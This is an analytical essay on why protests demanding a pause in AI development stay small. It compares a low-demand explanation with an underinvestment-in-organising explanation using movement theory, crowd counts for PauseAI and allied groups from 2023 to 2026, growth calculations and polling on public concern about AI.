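# Why AI Protests Are Small: Low Public Demand or Low Investment in Organising

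## What are the two explanations, and what evidence could separate them?

Campaign groups in several countries hold public demonstrations against the development of more powerful artificial intelligence. Some of these are pause protests, which mainly demand a halt or slowdown in work on the most capable AI systems. Pause protests are small. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people came to a rally by the group PauseAI on 21 November 2026. Concern about AI is far more common. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, cites a survey of the British public by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

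Part of this gap is easy to explain. Wanting regulation is a weaker demand than wanting a pause, and people can want a pause without wanting to spend a Saturday protesting for one. The dispute is over the rest of the gap, and whether many more people would come if competent organisers asked them.

The groups organising protests have different demands. PauseAI wants a formal moratorium on advanced AI and does not allow its members to break the law. PauseAI US, a separate organisation with Holly Elmore as executive director, campaigns for a pause in the United States. Stop AI campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability. Stop the AI Race rallied outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, in September 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Pull the Plug, a British group, has concerns ranging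 from copyright and surveillance to data centres. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asks for democratic oversight and regulation of AI.

The organisers of that last march, on 5 December 2026, wanted regulation and a halt to the expansion of data centres, so it was not strictly a pause protest. They had broader demands than PauseAI and the climate group Extinction Rebellion as an experienced partner, but Mills still put the crowd in the hundreds.

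### Two readings of a small crowd

According to the demand explanation, protests are small because few people want a pause strongly enough to act. The strongest version of this explanation is consistent with every poll, because agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. A pause can have low salience even for people who sincerely favour it, meaning that they care much more about rent, health care or immigration. If this explanation is right, more leaflets would not make protests much larger.

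*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Waging Nonviolence essay by a member of the protest research group Social Change Lab, argues that people are "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it" and that the risks feel abstract or distant. Elmore gave a narrower explanation, telling a podcast that her group's protests are often very small because the people who truly understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. *PauseAI* (2026), a Walsroder Zeitung article on why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets, profiles Benjamin Schmidt. He gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist in Germany and found that few others seemed interested in where the technology was heading.

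The investment explanation is that sympathisers may number in the millions, but little money and staff time has gone into organising them, so hardly any have had an invitation from someone they know. The institutions with money preferred an insider strategy of research, expert advice, lobbying, and jobs in government or AI companies. Social Change Lab concluded, in a report quoted by Transformer, that most advocacy had been of this kind and out of touch with the wider public. Felix De Simone, organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is already popular with Americans and that his group's job is to turn that popularity into action. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, also thinks the public needs to be told it has a voice more than it needs to be convinced.

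De Simone and Trazzi were discussing latent support, not budgets, so the claim about low funding needs separate evidence. An argument by the researcher Anton Leicht gives it some indirect support. Leicht opposed building a mass movement for AI safety because he thought crude slogans would dominate it and confuse the policy debate. He was not explaining why protests are small, but if funders reasoned as he does, they chose to hold back from organising, as the investment explanation requires.

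The two views are compatible. The Waging Nonviolence essay lists grievances and resources among five ingredients of a successful movement, and describes grievances over AI as fragmented and activism in general as short of money.

### Free riders, grievances and resources

Behind the dispute is an old problem in social science. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) the economist Mancur Olson considered collective goods, which reach everybody once they reach anybody. Clean air is one, and a pause in AI development would be another: whatever protection it gave would cover people who marched and people who stayed in bed. Suppose a pause is worth *B* to someone, a day at a march costs *C*, and one extra marcher raises the chance of success by *p*. Going pays only if

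*p* × *B* > *C*

If a pause in AI development is worth $100,000 to a protester and attending a protest costs her $50 in fares and lost time, going is worthwhile only if her presence raises the chance of a pause by at least 1 in 2,000. In any sizeable crowd, it won't. Olson concluded that a rational person will free-ride unless there are selective incentives, meaning rewards only for people who take part or penalties only for people who don't.

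Olson's free-rider argument explains why people stay home better than it explains why they protest. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, lists the standard objections. Somebody has to pay for the selective incentives, and raising that money is itself a collective action problem. Olson also assumed that people decide alone, when in fact they consult friends, feel loyalty and keep promises. The argument has a further problem when applied to AI, because free riding affects every cause and so cannot by itself explain why AI protests draw smaller crowds than protests for some other causes.

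The sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, took up Olson's challenge by asking who bears the costs. Most earlier scholars had explained movements by their members' grievances. McCarthy and Zald cited studies that found little or no link between deprivation and willingness to take part, and they proposed a much weaker assumption, borrowed from a textbook: there is "always enough discontent in any society" to support a movement if it is effectively organised and has the backing of some established elite group. They argued that which discontents turn into movements then depends on resources, chiefly money and labour, and allowed that organisations can also create grievances.

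Their example was Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. Older people plainly needed money for medical care, yet they joined groups to lobby for the programme only after a bill was before Congress. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, organised them. Someone who favours the investment explanation would say that AI safety funders could have played the AFL-CIO's role but did not.

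McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial and based it mainly on left-wing American organisations. The reading list for *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course on social movements, describes some of the paper's hypotheses as clearly wrong and others as quite useful.

The main reply is that grievances differ in ways that affect protest. In *The social psychology of protest*, Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013) accept the resource school's point that grievances "abound while protest does not", but still put grievances at the heart of every protest. Some grievances arise suddenly, from an unexpected threat to people's lives or rights. A meta-analysis they cite also found that feelings of dissatisfaction and indignation influence participation more than the judgement that one is getting less than one should. Poll questions about regulating AI mostly record judgements rather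 than such feelings.

Walgrave and Klandermans (2010), in *Patterns of Mobilisation*, complain that researchers came to neglect demand altogether. They studied the marches of 15 February 2003 against the Iraq war and asked participants in eight countries about their links to the organisers. Half had none, and in the United States and Britain the share was about 62%. When people feel strongly enough, then, a march can draw many participants who have no links to its organisers, although a coalition of organisations still had to call the march.

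### Turnout as a product

The two explanations become easier to compare once turnout is broken into parts:

turnout = *N* × *s* × *r* × *c*

Here *N* is the population, *s* the share who sympathise, *r* the share of sympathisers whom somebody asks to come (the reach), and *c* the share of those asked who come (the conversion rate). Protests are small because *s* and *c* are low, according to the demand explanation, or because *r* is low, according to the investment explanation.

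The classic study of such a sequence concerns a 1983 peace demonstration in The Hague against the deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Klandermans and Oegema (1987) distinguished four reasons for staying away: people don't sympathise, nobody tries to mobilise them, they lack motivation, or they want to go but meet an obstacle such as illness or work. The last two together determine *c*. Of the people sampled, 74% opposed the missiles and 4% attended, according to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals join movements.

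Dividing 4 by 74 gives 5.4%, so about one sympathiser in eighteen marched. This figure is the product of reach (*r*) and conversion (*c*), and doesn't give either one separately. If the organisers reached every sympathiser, the conversion rate was 5.4%, and if they reached half, it was 10.8%. Walgrave and Klandermans report that nobody whom the movement failed to target took part, so reach was a precondition for marching.

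In an imaginary country of 50 million adults, half favour a pause and 1,000 attend a protest, which is one sympathiser in 25,000. Perhaps every sympathiser was invited and nearly all ignored the invitation, so that *c* is 0.004%. Or perhaps 5.4% of those invited came, as the Dutch would have done with full reach, and the organisers invited only about 18,500 of the 25 million sympathisers. The poll and the head count are the same in both cases. We can tell them apart only by knowing how many people received a real invitation.

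Klandermans and Oegema found that formal channels, such as flyers, posters and advertisements, reached more people, but that personal links to someone who planned to go did more to motivate them. An advertising campaign could therefore raise *r* on paper but barely increase turnout. Mass organising, meaning recruiting, training and coordinating people, is a different kind of spending, and it can also use existing networks. The grievance behind the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 was much older than the boycott, but *Micromobilization* recounts that early American civil rights organisations could not mobilise widespread protest until local clergy led the boycott and used their churches to organise it.

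A second case in the same chapter suggests that limited reach explains some non-participation, but not all of it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, residents formed a group to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. Only 13% of those who shared its goals took part. When the researchers asked the other 87% why they had not, 26% said they did not know the group existed and another 8% said they had never been invited. Some 18% cited family and personal preoccupations, and 5% gave the reason closest to Olson's, that others could do the work.

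So lack of contact accounts for about a third of the absentees. If the group had reached them all, and they had joined at the same rate as the sympathisers it did reach, participation would have risen from 13% to about 18%, a useful gain that would still have left most sympathisers at home. The estimate is probably too high, since people who had never heard of the group may have cared less to begin with. An accident had also just forced more than 150,000 people in the area to leave their homes temporarily, and few AI campaigners are recruiting people with so immediate a grievance.

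The terms also affect one another. Klandermans notes that people who expect a tiny crowd see little point in joining it, and their absence helps keep it small. Years of weak organising could therefore lower the conversion rate. A researcher who measured that rate afterwards might attribute sympathisers' reluctance to come to low demand, even though it began with a lack of investment in organising.

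### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If weak demand is the main cause | If low investment is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | Many favour a pause, but few rank it among their chief concerns | Many favour a pause, a good number care a lot, and few have had an invitation to act |
| Added organisers | New staff contact many people and few come | People whom new staff contact come at rates normal for other causes |
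| Alarming news | Turnout jumps, even with no new staff | Concern rises, but turnout stays low until organisers follow up |
| Comparison movements | Well-funded campaigns on issues of similar salience also draw small crowds | Campaigns on issues of similar salience draw large crowds once they have money and staff |

None of these tests cleanly separates the two explanations. Polls are the weakest, because high support fits both. The important measure is whether support holds up when people weigh it against other concerns and the burden of acting.

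Adding organisers would be a more informative test, but a rise in attendance alone would not separate the two explanations. Turnout is the number of people asked multiplied by the share who attend, so asking twice as many people doubles turnout even when that share is very low. Better evidence would be the share itself, compared with the same figure for other causes, along with the cost of each additional marcher. A group that must contact 10,000 sympathisers to gain one marcher faces low demand, whatever its budget.

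Alarming news can change public feeling overnight while the number of organisers stays fixed, but the response to it doesn't isolate demand, because somebody still has to set a place and a time for a protest. The Waging Nonviolence essay argues that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist, so a shock that brings no crowd could mean that people didn't care or that no one was ready to organise them. PauseAI's rally in Berlin in September 2026 is ambiguous in this way. It came just after prominent warnings about superintelligence from the heads of large AI companies, but the local movement had barely begun, and Walsroder Zeitung reported that the rally was one of the first of its kind in Germany.

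Comparing AI protests with other movements is useful only if the comparison is fair. For example, a campaign against missiles due at a known base on a known date has a more concrete target than a campaign against AI software, which most of its opponents also use.

### Money, timing and growth

Better-funded groups may well draw bigger crowds, but that would prove little about the investment explanation, because public interest can bring in money rather than the other way round. Suppose that layoffs double the number of people in one city who worry about AI, and that donations to the local protest group and attendance at its next march both double as a result. Money and turnout would rise together even if the group spent none of the donations.

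The bias can also run the other way. If a funder sends organisers to the places where turnout has been worst, organising will look ineffective. Comparisons across causes are limited too, because, as Klandermans remarks, surprisingly little comparative information exists on the resources available to movements.

Stronger evidence would come from funding organisers for reasons unrelated to local interest. For example, a funder could choose ten of twenty similar cities by lottery, pay for organisers there, and count protest attendance in all twenty before and after. Without such an experiment, the order of events would still provide some evidence. The investment explanation gains support if attendance rises after organisers are hired while concern in polls stays flat, but not if attendance rises first and grants follow.

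There is also a possibility that neither explanation covers, which is that the protests are small because they are young. A single head count cannot reveal this, but two can give a doubling time, the time attendance takes to double at its current rate of growth. If attendance goes from *A*₁ to *A*₂ over a period *t*, then

doubling time = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*A*₂ ÷ *A*₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A movement whose largest protest grows from 250 people to 1,000 in twelve months has doubled twice, so its doubling time is six months. If that pace held, it would need another 6.6 doublings, or about 40 months, to reach 100,000.

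The formula is sensitive to errors in crowd counts, which are often wrong. If the earlier protest actually drew 350 people, the doubling time becomes nearly eight months and the wait for 100,000 attendees grows by about a year. The formula also doesn't show why attendance grew. Attendance can double because twice as many people care or because organisers asked twice as many.

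## How many people have attended AI pause protests, and how fast has attendance grown?

Two people attended PauseAI's first protest in Britain, in 2023. Its largest, in London on 21 November 2026, drew about 1,000 by one report and "hundreds" by another. Attendance has clearly grown, but the rate is hard to estimate because few of the protests in between have a reliable head count and the counts for the biggest ones differ.

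### From two people to sixty

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A news report from that week, which a blogger reposted as *rag tag group* (2023), describes a "small but devoted group" on a street corner.

A protest in London may have taken place a few days before the one in Brussels. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, describes a 2023 protest outside Google DeepMind's office attended only by him and the organiser, Alistair Stewart. It was probably the first entry in PauseAI's list of past protests, which has campaigners outside Google DeepMind from 19 to 22 May 2023 and in Brussels on 23 May.

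That list runs to February 2024 and has fifteen entries, two of them not officially PauseAI's. Eleven fall in the first twelve weeks, so the movement began with frequent, tiny protests. Because ten protests of six people draw as many as one protest of sixty, tracking only the largest protests will overstate the growth in total attendance.

PauseAI also spread its protests to more places. On 21 October 2023 it called protests in seven cities in six countries, from San Francisco to Melbourne, and *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) confirms that the international protests went ahead. Campaigners gathered again on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting the first AI Safety Summit. In May 2024 PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries, roughly double the number seven months earlier. In February 2025 it held what it describes as a still larger round,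 which added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The number of countries is weak evidence of attendance, because a movement can add countries without any one crowd getting bigger.

The first useful baseline is from 30 June 2025, when about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI UK's largest protest before that spring had drawn fewer than 50. The June figure is an imperfect baseline because the protest was on a Monday, when most people are at work, and because PauseAI had brought about 60 volunteers to London that month for a training conference. Some of the volunteers had come from abroad, so visitors may have made up a good part of the crowd.

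In September 2025 three campaigners went on hunger strike, Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind in London. In a head count, each of them counts the same as a passer-by who joins a march for ten minutes, so turnout is a poor guide to how strongly the most committed campaigners feel.

### Marches of hundreds

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and several smaller groups marched past the offices of technology companies around King's Cross in London. They had billed the march as the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. Estimates of its size differ by more than a factor of ten.

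PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 at the peak and reported that Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* reported "a few hundred people". Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking Spectator column almost certainly about the same event, found 100 activists at the opening rally. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands of other people".

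Most of these figures are compatible. Evans was describing the warm-up before the march, while Pull the Plug counted attendance over the whole day, when some people may have come only for the assembly and the free food. The figure of "thousands" can't be right. About 300 seems the best estimate for the march itself, although Transformer does not say who made its estimate, and it may have come from the organisers.

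Stop the AI Race held two marches of similar size in San Francisco. Dada (2026), in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, put the first, in March 2026, at nearly 200 people, including members of PauseAI and of QuitGPT, a campaign that reports millions of pledges to use AI tools less or give them up. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported "hundreds" at the second, on 11 July, for the local news site Mission Local. The writer Robin Sloan, who marched, estimated the crowd in the "low hundreds" (Sloan (2026), *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). The organisers wanted the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to a pause if all the other labs credibly did the same. Sloan liked having one clear demand that the companies could meet, and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

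In September 2026, after AI researchers' warnings about extinction made the news, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days, according to Foot. The street protests that month were much smaller. Foot and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) both covered PauseAI UK's demonstration outside Downing Street on Tuesday the 15th, but neither gave a count. In San Francisco, Barmann's *Tuesday Morning Topline* (2026) announced a Stop the AI Race march for that Thursday, where Torrez found about two dozen protesters. On Friday, a hostile blog post by Eastman (2026), *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, described a "small but vocal contingent" outside OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, campaigners in several American cities held a nationwide protest, which included the rally outside OpenAI covered in KQED's *'Freeze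 AI Now'* (2026).

PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. Mills reports about 1,000 people but does not say who counted them, and the number may well be PauseAI's own. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report from the next day by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes the marchers as "hundreds", the word the agency also used for the crowd in February. A reporter who believed 1,000 had come would probably have written that, though the two reports don't strictly conflict, since "about 1,000" could mean 900.

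Even the higher figure is small compared with the number of sign-ups in September. If "tens of thousands" means only 20,000, and everyone who marched in November had signed up, then one in twenty of those who signed up marched. Many of the others presumably lived too far from London to come.

Two weeks later, hundreds of people marched with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug from the same starting point. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* had advertised "a major national demonstration" with pay-what-you-like buses.

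The table below gives the main events, with a dash where there is no count.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Organisers' count | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 (probably 19–22) | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | 2 | – |
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft | PauseAI | – | "small" (*rag tag group*) |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven cities, six countries | PauseAI | – | – |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | PauseAI | – | – |
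| 12 February 2024 | San Francisco, OpenAI | PauseAI | – | – |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries | PauseAI | – | – |
| February 2025 | Worldwide | PauseAI | – | – |
| 30 June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | – | about 60; "a few dozen" (Transformer) |
| September 2025 | San Francisco and London | Individual hunger strikers | 3 | – |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | over 300 (PauseAI); 500 all day (Pull the Plug) | 300 at peak (Transformer); 100 at the start (Evans) |
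| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | – | nearly 200 (Dada) |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | – | "hundreds" (Hunter); "low hundreds" (Sloan) |
| 15 September 2026 | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK | – | – |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce | Stop the AI Race | – | about 24 (Torrez) |
| October 2026 | Across the United States | "Freeze AI Now" | – | – |
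| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI | about 1,000 (probably PauseAI's figure) | "hundreds" (Anadolu Ajansı) |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | – | hundreds (Mills) |

### Does attendance double every seven months?

In the first half of 2026, PauseAI UK wrote that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months since it began, and described the trend as only very roughly exponential. It did not publish the counts behind the claim.

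The claim that attendance doubled every seven months is hard to reconcile with Miller's account of the first protest. Starting from two people in May 2023, attendance would have reached about 54 by February 2026 at that rate, but around 300 came. Reaching 300 would have required a first crowd of about 11. PauseAI UK may have measured growth from a later, larger protest, which would be sensible because one extra person at a two-person protest would greatly change the estimated growth rate.

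November's march is a fairer test, because PauseAI UK made its claim before it took place. The march came 8.7 months after February's, so the prediction was

300 × 2^(8.7 ÷ 7) ≈ 710 people.

"Hundreds" is too vague to show whether this prediction was met, since a crowd of 1,000 would exceed it and a crowd of 500 would fall well short. PauseAI UK also aimed for a protest at least twice as large as February's, which it achieved if at least 600 people came.

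Any doubling time calculated from these events is subject to the same uncertainty. The next table applies the formula from the previous section to London, taking 500 as one possible reading of "hundreds".

| From | To | Months between | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (February 2026) | 1,000 (November 2026) | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| 300 (February 2026) | 500 (November 2026) | 8.7 | 11.9 |
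| 500 (February 2026, whole day) | 1,000 (November 2026) | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 60 (June 2025) | 300 (February 2026) | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| 60 (June 2025) | 1,000 (November 2026) | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| 60 (June 2025) | 500 (November 2026) | 16.7 | 5.5 |

If Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for February is correct and 500 people also attended in November, attendance did not grow, so it has no doubling time.

If a count is wrong by a factor of two, the estimated number of doublings is off by one. One such error can badly distort the growth estimate for February to November 2026, when attendance doubled fewer than two times even on the generous figures. It matters less for June 2025 to November 2026, when attendance doubled three or four times, so the longer comparison is more reliable. On that comparison, PauseAI UK's claim looks modest. A doubling time as long as seven months would mean that only about 310 people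 came in November.

The evidence from San Francisco supports the claim much less clearly. Attendance there was doubling about every four and a half months if the July march drew 350 people, but had not grown since March if it drew 200. The September protest drew two dozen people, which shows that growth in one city need not carry over to another, but it was held on a weekday morning, so the low turnout does not show that support had collapsed.

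### Who was marching, and on which days

February's march is the hardest to compare with the other protests because two campaigns with different aims organised it together. PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug were there in equal numbers, but a marcher who had looked at the online sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug outnumbered PauseAI by three to one. The sign-ups are an uncertain guide because PauseAI's page for the event listed 92 people at one point before the march, less than a third of the number who eventually marched.

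If the 300 were split equally, PauseAI's share was 150. If PauseAI was outnumbered three to one, its share was 75. From a base of 60 in June 2025, growth to 150 gives a doubling time of six months, and growth to 75 gives about two years. Much of the apparent surge that winter may have come from PauseAI marching with people already worried about something else. Transformer's reporter met a group of picture-book authors and illustrators who feared for their work, and marchers who brought up data centres and their use of water.

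Subtracting all of these people would be wrong, though, because a person's main fear does not determine which policy they support. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer worried mainly about nature, creativity and who controls the technology, but still wrote that the marchers "were asking for a pause".

Counting only PauseAI's share of the February attendance also raises the estimated growth rate from February to November, because PauseAI organised the November march alone and none of its attendance is excluded. The doubling time is five months if attendance grew from 150 to 500, and a little over three if it grew from 150 to 1,000. Comparing June 2025 with November 2026 avoids this problem because PauseAI led both protests. However, the June protest was on a Monday and the November one on a Saturday, which must explain some of the difference between 60 people and several hundred.

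The London figures used here are also biased because they all come from events that PauseAI described as its largest to date. Even if attendance only fluctuated around a fixed level, the largest crowd so far would sometimes rise and never fall. Chance alone can't turn two people into several hundred, so the growth is real, but a series of records makes it look smoother and faster than it was. Miller said in February that every protest his group held was bigger than the last, which is impossible to check because of the missing counts. An average of all PauseAI's London protests in each year would be a better measure, but PauseAI would need to count the small ones too.

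### Where the trend would lead

PauseAI UK has described a scenario in which a million people march on Westminster after an AI disaster. If its marches drew 1,000 people in November 2026 and attendance doubled every seven months, they would draw 100,000 in October 2030 and a million in September 2032. If attendance doubled every five months, it would reach a million in early 2031. In the pessimistic case, starting with 500 people that November and doubling every twelve months, it would reach a million in 2037.

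These dates are more than six years apart solely because one assumes that 500 people walked to Downing Street on one Saturday and the other assumes 1,000. There is also little reason to expect any constant growth rate to last. PauseAI UK argues for one because people differ in how much evidence they need before they start to worry, and each advance in AI gives more of them enough. If this is right, and the amount of evidence people need follows a bell curve, as PauseAI UK assumes, the number of worried people would grow quickly until half the population was worried and more slowly after that. Attendance would also depend on how many of the worried people turned up.

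A small movement can double easily by recruiting a few dozen friends of its members, but to grow from 100,000 marchers to 200,000 it must find as many new people as it had gathered in its whole history. If attendance at PauseAI's London marches kept doubling every five months, it would exceed the population of the United Kingdom in 2033. Growth therefore has to slow well before then, but three or four head counts from the movement's first years can't show when.

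## What does the public want done about AI, and how much does it care?

Half of American adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and four in five would accept slower progress in return for safety rules. Neither figure measures support for a pause or how much people care about getting one.

### How worried people are

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, according to New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025). Other repeated surveys also found worry rising. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, a survey of about 5,600 Americans in early 2025, found more worry in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked about six uses of AI in 2022–23 and again in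 their next survey, and DIGIT reports that concern grew about all six. By March 2026, seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Many worried people also like AI. Across 32 countries, Ipsos found that nearly equal numbers of people were excited and nervous about it, and many were both. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on more than 2,000 interviews with Americans, found that positive feeling and concern had both grown. The 50% in Pew's survey could therefore include people who use a chatbot every day and are only slightly more nervous than pleased.

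People also worry more about society than about themselves. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that 55% of participants expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves. The top concerns were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Existing AI systems can already produce misinformation and scams, so a pause in building more capable ones would leave much of the problem in place. The same is true of facial recognition in policing, which concerned 57% of black people and 39% of the wider population, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. A poll that adds these worries together will overstate how many people have a reason to join a pause protest.

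### Regulation is more popular than a pause needs it to be

Support for regulation is even more widespread than worry about AI. Diffusion's *UK Compass* surveyed 2,774 adults, and the longer version, the *UK AI Compass Report*, reports that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. Only 10% had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. In California, where many AI companies are based, 70% of the more than 1,400 people polled saw a need for "strong laws", according to Futurism.

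None of these questions included a drawback. Gallup included one in 2025, and 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly as a result. This is better evidence of public support for slowing down than answers to a simple question about regulation, because respondents had to accept a trade-off. But the drawback was abstract and would mainly affect AI companies. Accepting some delay as a side effect of safety rules is also a weaker position than wanting a halt.

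Social Change Lab, which researches protest, wrote in a funding proposal on the website Manifund that polls consistently find majorities in favour of pausing risky AI research. The word "risky" makes it easy to agree, because hardly anyone favours risky research and a respondent can support pausing it while believing that most current research is safe.

### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in a survey question can change the results substantially. In August 2025, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that 35% of Americans called AI a good thing and 44% a bad thing. On a question in the same survey about AI's impact on the world, the positive share was almost half as large, at 18%, while the negative share was slightly higher, at 49%.

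How a pollster adds up the answers matters just as much. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* asked 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025 how concerned they were about "loss of human oversight in AI use". Their answers support three very different headlines, depending on how they are added up.

| Who counts as concerned | Share |
|---|---|
| Only people who are "extremely" concerned | 31% |
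| People who are "extremely" or "very" concerned | 58% |
| Everyone who is at least "somewhat" concerned | 85% |

Verasight led with the 85% figure, but the 31% figure is more useful for predicting turnout because people who are only somewhat concerned about an issue rarely march over it.

Experiments also suggest that some of the concern is shallow. Hoes and Gilardi found that exposing people to stories about existential risk made them more concerned about catastrophe, in a study of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. It did not make them less concerned about more immediate harms, which should reassure campaigners. But the increase means that some of the concern in any poll may be a reaction to what respondents have recently read, and may fade as quickly as it arose.

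The public's preference for regulation seems real, even if it is not strong. When Diffusion made respondents choose between competing policies, they favoured regulation by between three and seven to one on the four clearest trade-offs, but divided almost evenly over digital ID and the sharing of health service data. If they had simply been agreeing with whatever was put to them, they would probably have answered all of these questions in the same way.

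### Did concern about losing control of AI halve?

Some AI safety campaigners cite a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI. The survey supposedly found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If concern did fall that much, it would strongly support the low-demand explanation, because the fear most closely tied to a pause would have declined while campaigners were trying to spread it.

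The claim of a two-year fall from 67% is probably wrong. Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025 for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). A single survey cannot measure a change over two years, so the 67% would have to come from an earlier survey, with a different sample and perhaps a different question. There is no mention of a fall in the report's press release, where the only 67% is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI.

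The claim also conflicts with a paper led by two of Seismic's own staff. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) puts concern about loss of control at around 60% and describes it as "holding steady". Its evidence for stability is weak too, since it compares a British government survey from 2023 with Seismic's survey of five countries.

A change in who counts as concerned could easily produce a fall of this size. In Verasight's results, leaving out the people who are "very" concerned lowers the total from 58% to 31%. The surveys that repeated their questions found worry about AI rising, although they did not ask specifically about loss of control. That fear may have grown or shrunk a little since 2023, but there is no good evidence that it halved.

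### Where AI ranks among other problems

Seismic's survey is more reliable on how important people think AI is, because one round of interviews is enough to measure this. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Another survey asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons.

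These rankings may understate how much people care about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public sees AI as making other problems worse, not as a separate problem. Swedes seem to think this way. In a survey by Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, they considered war, terrorism, crime and violence the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make them worse. A Swede who lists crime as her main concern could have strong feelings about AI that the ranking misses. But to bring her to a pause protest, an organiser would have to persuade her that stopping AI development is a good way to reduce crime.

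The rankings from 2025 are also out of date. GZERO Media reported in June 2026 that AI had become a top global concern. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published that spring, cites an NBC News poll in which American voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Net opinion is a poor measure of intensity because it counts mild annoyance the same as serious worry. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign in September 2026, which is better evidence that salience has risen, because signing up requires people to act.

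### Which concerns move people to act

The best way to measure how much people care about an issue is to ask what they have done about it. Pew Research Center does this for climate change, asking Americans whether they have attended a protest, volunteered or given money in the past year. Asking the same questions about AI would be more useful than another poll on how worried people are.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab published a preregistered randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act to prevent extinction.

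Seismic ran a similar test in the United States in October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 people 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw every message about three times. Jobs ranked as the most compelling theme, children second and existential risk last.

The two studies had similar results for extinction but for little else. Jobs came first in the American study but well behind the environment in the British one, perhaps because the American study had no environmental theme. The choice of messages also affected the results. Mental health scored badly in the American study largely because of one sentence about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked its messages as the best about as often as the worst. With three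 messages per theme, better writing might have raised the score for extinction too. Existential risk was less unpopular among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth of six.

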